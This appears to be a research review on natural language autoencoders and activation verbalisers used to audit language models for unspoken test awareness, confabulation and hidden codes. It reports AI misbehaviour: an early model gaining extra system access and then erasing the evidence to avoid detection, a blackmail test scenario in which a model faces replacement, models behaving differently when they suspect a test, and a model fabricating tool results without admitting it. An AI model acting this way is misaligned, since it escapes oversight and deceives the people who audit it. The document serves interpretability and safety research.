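Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers later used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. In another investigation, an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra access to a system and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Besides NLAs, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features.

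### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers can count how often a model mentions this suspicion, but it may suspect a test without saying so. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

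To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A transcript counted as aware if a grading model flagged at least one of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers had graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grading model gave the same grade 97% of the time.

A transcript counts as flagged if the grader flags any one of its descriptions, so small error rates add up. If the grader had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each description, independently of the others, it would flag about 40% of transcripts. Transcripts from real use are therefore an essential comparison. The grader flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged less than 1% of ordinary claude.ai conversations.

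The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of these the model never mentioned being tested. It reached 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. The 5% threshold is rough, since a result of 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. But errors are unlikely to explain the highest figures, because the rate on claude.ai was low.

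The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly mentioned a test. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens often missed the passage where the model voiced its suspicion. Even descriptions of tokens right next to such a passage did not mention the suspicion, which is a more serious problem than sampling.

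Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether the measure rose or fell accordingly. The comparison between evaluations and real use was one such test.

In another experiment, they steered the model by subtracting its activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a matched prompt stating that it was being tested, then adding the difference at every layer. On all six evaluations, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the steering also changed the activations that the NLA described, so the NLA could have detected the added vector even if the model's beliefs had not changed.

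They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the margin of error.

The NLA may detect artificial-looking prompts rather than the model's belief that it is being tested. The grader counted a description that mentioned "MMLU-style question conventions" as awareness, but a model can recognise the style of a benchmark without concluding that it is taking one. Realistic rewrites can't separate these explanations, because they make a prompt seem both less artificial and less likely to be a test. A better comparison would use artificial-looking prompts from real users, such as students who paste in exam questions. The researchers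 did include real conversations flagged for harmful requests or jailbreaks, which resemble safety tests, and measured awareness stayed low there.

It is also unclear how much the suspicion affects behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. This could mean the model behaves somewhat worse in real use than in tests. But Anthropic also suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would consider this in real use too.

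Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation would be simpler, but the model could notice clues it had missed at the time, or answer dishonestly. An NLA receives one activation instead of the whole transcript, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect it to add fewer new conclusions. They use the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

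Newer models more often mention that they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a significantly higher rate than in earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary, notes an increase in Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. One set of measurements showed the opposite, but Anthropic believes it is wrong. These rates don't measure how often the models suspect a test without mentioning it.

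### Measuring what helps an auditor

Bazzani and Mossing built tests that resemble an auditor's questions but have checkable answers. One tests whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Qwen3 8B receives 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If it chooses that option but answers correctly without the hint, the hint caused the error. If it gives the same wrong answer either way, the hint made no difference. A judge has to use the NLA's description of the last square to tell the two cases apart.

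This test is harder than the similar one by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues because it requires working out what the model would have done with a different prompt. In their test, the question is whether the square marks right or wrong options, and the answer is in the text.

In another test, the model has to find information with a broken tool, and it makes something up without admitting it. The NLA succeeds if its description indicates that the information is fake, for example by mentioning "mock license records". Only about 1% of honest transcripts triggered a false alarm, but the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare NLAs.

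They used the other tests to compare their baseline NLA, which reads layer 24, with NLAs that receive more information. The baseline found six of the secret words more reliably in activations from early layers than in those from layer 24, the only layer it had trained on. An NLA that receives 28 layers was better at finding these words and did about as well or better on the other tests. Adding a learned summary of earlier tokens helped identify when a book was written but made little difference on the other tests.

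More input also makes it easier for an NLA to copy the text. An NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, not far below the complete NLA's roughly 0.8. High reconstruction scores can therefore come largely from quoting the text, though the 12-token NLA did not do noticeably worse on most of the auditing tests.

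The best version combined the 28 layers, the summary of earlier tokens and a short final phase that rewarded true claims. It improved on the baseline in most tests, but not in detecting the influence of hints or estimating a blogger's age. Longer training did not help with these two, perhaps because the activations contain little of the information needed. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study in which several interpretability methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

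Longer training made the NLA's descriptions worse on book periods and mathematics techniques. The NLA had reported this information earlier in training, so missing information can't explain the decline. It kept getting better at finding secret words for most of the training, so the best point to stop depends on what the auditor is looking for.

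## Whether the descriptions are true of the vectors

Suppose a model reads a passage about a Korean royal court, and a verbaliser describes one of the model's activations. According to the description, the passage is a historical chronicle that mentions King Jungjong, and the model is about to complete the name of a dynasty. An auditor could ask four separate questions about it:

- Does the passage mention King Jungjong?
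- Could someone have written the same description from the passage alone?
- Is the model really about to complete the name of a dynasty, and does this activation help it to do so?
- Does the wording carry information that the reconstructor can use but a human reader would miss?

The answers to these questions can differ. An auditor would learn nothing new from a perfect summary of the passage. A description that names the wrong king could still be right about what the model will write next. Most of the evidence concerns the first two questions, because researchers can check a description against the text far more easily than against the model's computation.

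### What the text alone reveals

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verbalisers provide privileged information, meaning information about a model that only its internal states reveal. Li and colleagues examined Patchscopes and the trained decoder of Pan and colleagues on questions that earlier work had used to evaluate both. For example, the target model reads a text about the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, without activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

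| Method | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Ministral 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder, with activations | 64 | 61 |
| Patchscopes, with activations | 38 | 27 |
| Ordinary model, text only | 64 | 68 |

The activations gave the verbalisers no overall advantage, even though the scoring favoured them. An answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens, which penalised the wordier ordinary model, and Patchscopes got one attempt for each layer where the vector could be inserted. With Llama, however, the trained decoder was significantly better on two kinds of question about athletes.

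Li and colleagues tested whether the decoder could have answered using only the input text. They trained another model to reconstruct that text from Llama's activations at layer 15, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 64%. A decoder could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge. It may instead find the answers in the activations, and its accuracy on these questions doesn't show which it does.

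### Knowledge from the wrong model

A better test needs facts that only the target model knows. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, then asked the verbalisers for six attributes of each person, such as country and favourite food. In one version the facts fitted the associations of the person's name, in another they shuffled the facts between people, and in a third they made up both the names and the facts. The trained decoder named the right country 72% of the time in the first version and 3% in the second. In the third, neither verbaliser got any of the six attributes right, although the target model had learned them.

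The shuffled version suggests this happened because the verbalisers recovered the name and guessed the answer from it. When given activations from a model that had learned the shuffled facts, they gave the original, stereotypical answer more often than the one the target model had learned.

Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which they trained the verbaliser, but not the target model, on the invented people. A faithful verbaliser would have had no information about these people to report, but the trained decoder answered 12–45% of questions correctly, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24–50%. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but guesses also come from the verbaliser rather than the target's activations.

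Li and colleagues conclude that a verbaliser may need training on the same data as the model it describes, and that evaluations have to control for where an answer comes from. They still consider verbalisation promising. Their experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and verbalisers that predate activation oracles, which are trained more broadly. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles can recover biographical facts that a model learned in fine-tuning and that are absent from the input text. The complete failure on made-up people may therefore not apply to verbalisers with broader training.

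### Reconstructing nearby text

Activation oracles may be especially prone to recovering text, because more than half of their training consists of predicting nearby tokens. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* argues that this text inversion explains many of their apparent successes. The accompanying post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes several tests of the Qwen3 oracles in which nearby text can't help.

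One test used 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version that left out necessary information, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers took 54 neutral fragments from Qwen's solutions, such as "That means we only need to", that could follow either version. Qwen's activations on the same fragment differed between versions because it had processed different problems. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. It also reported that information was missing in 59% of the cases where the problem was complete.

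In another test, the oracle had to distinguish ordinary answers from ones that Qwen had changed to suit a user's stated preference without mentioning that preference in its reasoning. Given the whole response, the oracle had an AUC of 0.60. (AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A linear probe reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, so it is unclear how much information the activations contained. The test also used only ten prompts of each kind.

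The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. About 10% of its answers were both correct and specific, but half of those were in cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 solutions so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, leaving the probed tokens unchanged. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

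The verbaliser's own knowledge was a problem here too. The researchers asked the oracle about subjects that Qwen avoids, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Oracle training had apparently weakened Qwen's censorship. They recommend running every test once without activations, which takes little effort and would expose this problem immediately.

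The best evidence against the text-inversion critique comes from the word-game models of Torrielli and colleagues. On identical text, the NLAs named each model's own secret word far more often than another model's. Neither text inversion nor the verbaliser's knowledge can explain this difference. Li and colleagues propose a similar test, in which two models respond differently to the same input and the verbaliser's answer should change with the activations.

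The Qwen3 oracles also passed a test of this kind. When the researchers steered Qwen weakly with a vector for pirates, its text hardly changed and a language model reading the text detected no difference, but the oracle did. So verbalisers can report things that the text doesn't reveal. But in both successes the researchers had planted a single distinct concept, while the failures involved less distinct states, such as lacking a number or giving way to a user.

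*Building Better Activation Oracles* comes with a public set of tests, AObench, partly because text inversion makes oracles so hard to evaluate.

### False claims about the text

Reconstruction training doesn't remove the tendency to guess. Chalnev reported interim results for his own verbaliser-reconstructor pair in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026). The verbaliser's outputs were often plausible but were mostly guesses about the surrounding text.

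Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often such guesses are wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the NLA's descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's vectors into separate claims and compared each with the text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text doesn't mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text.

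Repetition is a useful sign that a claim is true. The researchers described each of the last ten tokens of a text, and claims in the final description were more often true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. But false claims can also recur. Blasi Núñez and colleagues' NLAs produced "book" for nearly every word-game model, regardless of the model's secret.

The reconstructor can also be used to check claims. Deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting a related one increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences hold on average but are noisy within a single transcript, so an auditor can't rely on them to judge a single claim.

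If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do, further training should reduce the share of false claims. In the Claude NLAs, that share was substantial and stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training recipe on Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 1.5 8B, and used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to check each claim against the source text. The share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support rose as reconstruction improved. An index combining this share with writing defects correlated with the FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes the false claims.

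Anthropic's released NLAs for four open models had the same fault, with between 76% and 93% of their claims unsupported or contradicted by the text. On average, these claims made up more than half of each description. The descriptions were still informative, since DeepSeek could use a description alone to pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

A false claim can still be informative. One of Lek and colleagues' source texts says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave three different real names, all wrong. But it correctly conveyed that the sentence stated someone's real name, which is a good guide to the text that comes next and probably to the activation.

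The two studies may disagree about the trend because they used different target models and judges. Lek and colleagues also used a strict standard. The text before the activation must support a claim, so a correct guess about the next sentence might not qualify. Neither study found that descriptions become more truthful as reconstruction improves.

### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues looked for the fault in the reward. An ordinary reconstructor answers each description with a single vector u. If the activation H and the guess u both have length 1, the smallest expected error for a description z is

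min E‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that lead to description z. Nothing else about those activations affects the error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but right and left average to zero, just as all four do. The smallest error is therefore 2 with or without the description, and the verbaliser earns nothing for useful information.

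Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and asks it to remove the noise. The copy is

x = aH + bε

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. Suppose the activation points right, at (1, 0), a is 0.6, and the noisy copy lands at (0.5, 0.5), equally close to right and up. Without a description, the best estimate of the activation is about (0.22, 0.22), with a squared error of 0.66. The word "horizontal" rules out up and down, so the estimate becomes (0.44, 0) and the error falls to 0.32.

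The verbaliser's reward combines such errors over many levels of noise:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8, where the copy is nearly all noise, to 8, where it is nearly all signal. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the description, R is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the description. In the example, "horizontal" adds about log 2 to R because it halves the number of possibilities.

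The table compares the released NLAs with Lek and colleagues' own standard and Flow versions. "Text properties" is how accurately a judge could infer features such as topic and tense from the description. "Behaviour" is the score for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Target model | Method | Text properties (%) | Behaviour (%) | Unsupported or contradicted claims (%) | Writing defects per description |
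|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Released | 79.4 | 82.7 | 92.6 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 79.7 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Released | 84.7 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 84.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Standard | 77.5 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
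| Apertus 1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims by 9 to 17 points compared with the standard method, with little loss of usefulness. But at least six claims in ten still lacked support. The share of such claims stayed near or below its level after the initial fine-tuning on summaries throughout Flow-NLA training, so most of the problem exists before reinforcement learning begins. A likely reason is that the summaries contain specific details, and the verbaliser learns to write equally specific text from a vector that may not contain those details.

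The argument about four directions also doesn't explain why the descriptions became more truthful. It shows that the new reward credits more kinds of information, but the reward would also credit a false detail that narrows down the possibilities. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't guarantee that the text supports the descriptions. They also mention technical differences between the runs that make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the reward.

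### Hidden codes

Because the verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a code that no human reader would notice. The verbaliser might learn to signal something by the order of its paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by changing the descriptions and measuring how much the FVE fell. Shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French all caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. The reconstructor evidently relies mostly on meaning that survives translation.

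Two other changes, condensing a description to two or three sentences and rewriting it to remove contradictions, lowered the FVE substantially. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't consider this clear evidence of a code, because both changes remove information. Still, the second result is a small problem for human readers. If a description gives three incompatible names, a sensible reader discounts all of them, but the reconstructor may be using them.

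These tests also can't detect a code that lies in what the verbaliser chooses to mention. Suppose it mentioned a particular king whenever a text was about court politics. Paraphrasing the description, shuffling it or translating it into French would leave the king in place. The reconstructor would learn that the king indicates court politics, but a reader would see only a false claim. Some confabulations could work like this, though nobody has shown that they do.

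### Telling a true account from a false one

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, approached the reader's problem through emergent communication, the study of how artificial agents develop languages to cooperate. In one type of game, a listener uses a speaker's message to reconstruct what the speaker saw. In another, the listener uses the message to pick the right candidate from several similar ones. NLA training is a game of the first type, but an auditor trying to tell which of two accounts of a model is true is playing the second, which the verbaliser was not trained for.

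Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee success in the picking game. Suppose the verbaliser V swaps the words "reward" and "penalty" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor R swaps them back before it reads. The same holds for any reversible relabelling σ of the descriptions:

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

Every reconstruction stays the same, but a human reader gets the opposite meaning. The penalty for drifting from the initial writing style makes such a swap unlikely in practice. Denamganaï also notes that the proof does not settle whether better reconstruction comes with better readability in the NLAs that training produces.

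To test this, Denamganaï used 96 conversations for Qwen2.5 7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, and then up to eight rivals to each account that changed one or two claims, such as "time-traveling" for "reality-shifting". Monitors ranked the accounts using only the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation. The score is

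gain = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A is the share of rivals that the true account outranks, and A₀ is the same share when the description comes from a different conversation. The subtraction is necessary because monitors can sometimes spot the true account without any evidence. If A is 0.615 and A₀ is 0.56, the gain is about 12%.

That was the gain for a language model reading the descriptions of Qwen. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. The same language model gained 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for identifying which of several conversations they came from, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen. They therefore identify a conversation fairly well without establishing its details, which agrees with the finding that themes are more reliable than specifics.

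A private code between verbaliser and reconstructor doesn't explain the low gains, because Gemma's reconstructor, which never trained with Qwen's verbaliser, gained at least as much from Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor did. Gemma's reconstructor had some advantage in reading Gemma's descriptions, but it also couldn't reliably tell true accounts from false ones. Other methods did no better. The language model gained 19% from the answers of an activation oracle for Gemma and at most 7% from the logit lens, although Denamganaï gave the oracle only a generic request and an activation from a layer it wasn't trained on.

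The comparison with the full conversation is a demanding test for any verbaliser, since one activation near the end need not contain every detail of what came before. A second experiment avoids this problem and is one of the few direct tests of whether descriptions report what a model is doing. Both models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a run without the hint showed whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors recovered little about its effect.

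### Identifying and explaining

Šekrst and Geld argue that this kind of failure follows from what reconstruction requires. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training rewards a description for how closely the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.
2. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor has to know which activation it is, but not what that activation does in the model.
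3. A description can contain both kinds of statement. One part might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", which identifies it. Another might say that the model is deciding to soften bad news, which explains it.
4. The explanation earns a reward only if it moves the reconstruction closer to the activation, so a false explanation that moves it equally close earns just as much as a true one.
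5. Good reconstruction therefore can't show that the explanation is true.

They contrast this with an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature for Texas was active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in the predicted way. The reconstruction score does not test an explanation in this way.

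True claims helped the reconstructor more than false ones in the experiment that deleted claims, which looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that related false claims also helped more than unrelated ones, which is expected if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the activation. True claims about a text are the closest on average. The deleted claims were also all about the text, so the experiment didn't test any explanation of what the model was doing. A reward for truth should also have made false claims rarer during training, but this did not happen in the Claude NLAs, and still less in those of Lek and colleagues.

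The argument shows that the FVE doesn't prove an explanation true, but it doesn't show that the explanations are usually false. If true explanations tend to give closer reconstructions than false ones, a good reconstruction would be weak evidence that an explanation is true, much as it is for claims about the text. No experiment has measured whether they do, and measuring it would be hard without another way to find out what an activation does.

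The edits that changed a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and an even-number reward into a penalty are a stronger objection. It seems odd that changing the words would change the model's behaviour in the intended direction if they only identified an activation. Šekrst and Geld answer that the new word points to a different region of the activation space, and the reconstructor produces a vector from that region. The evidence for what the vector does came from the model's output under steering. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a wrong word that pointed to the same region.

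This answer is right about the score, but whoever gives it concedes a good deal. Anyone can use an NLA to test its own explanations by editing a claim, building the vector and seeing what the model does. Šekrst and Geld recommend this procedure. They say the auditor should mark an explanation as unverified if editing it leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If the reconstruction changes, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare the result with what the explanation predicts.

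Even a successful edit doesn't confirm the original description. Suppose the verbaliser generates a false description, that a model is softening bad news, and an auditor changes "softening" to "exaggerating". The resulting vector might well make the model exaggerate, because the reconstructor can produce a vector for exaggeration even when the original description is false. A better test is to remove the claimed content without replacing it and see whether the model stops doing what the description says it does.

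Šekrst and Geld also complain that such tests aren't always available. Anthropic advises users to treat descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. This works for rhymes and arithmetic, but an auditor looking for hidden goals or strategic deception may have nothing to compare the description with. For evaluation awareness, existing checks show that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but not that this state is a belief. Šekrst and Geld compare the situation to a choice-blindness experiment in which people chose one of two photographed faces and the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants then gave fluent reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers knew the reasons were wrong only because they had a separate record of the choice.

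They therefore want reports to separate statements that identify an activation from those that explain it, and to mark untested explanations as hypotheses. Audits of suspected deception should require a steering test before recording an explanation as a finding. They also propose using the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model's processing. Using Lek and colleagues' figures, an auditor working with one of the released NLAs would start by assuming that at least three quarters of the claims about processing are wrong. This assumption is probably too pessimistic as a general rule, because a claim the text doesn't support can still be true, and a broad claim about what a model is doing may be more reliable than an invented name.
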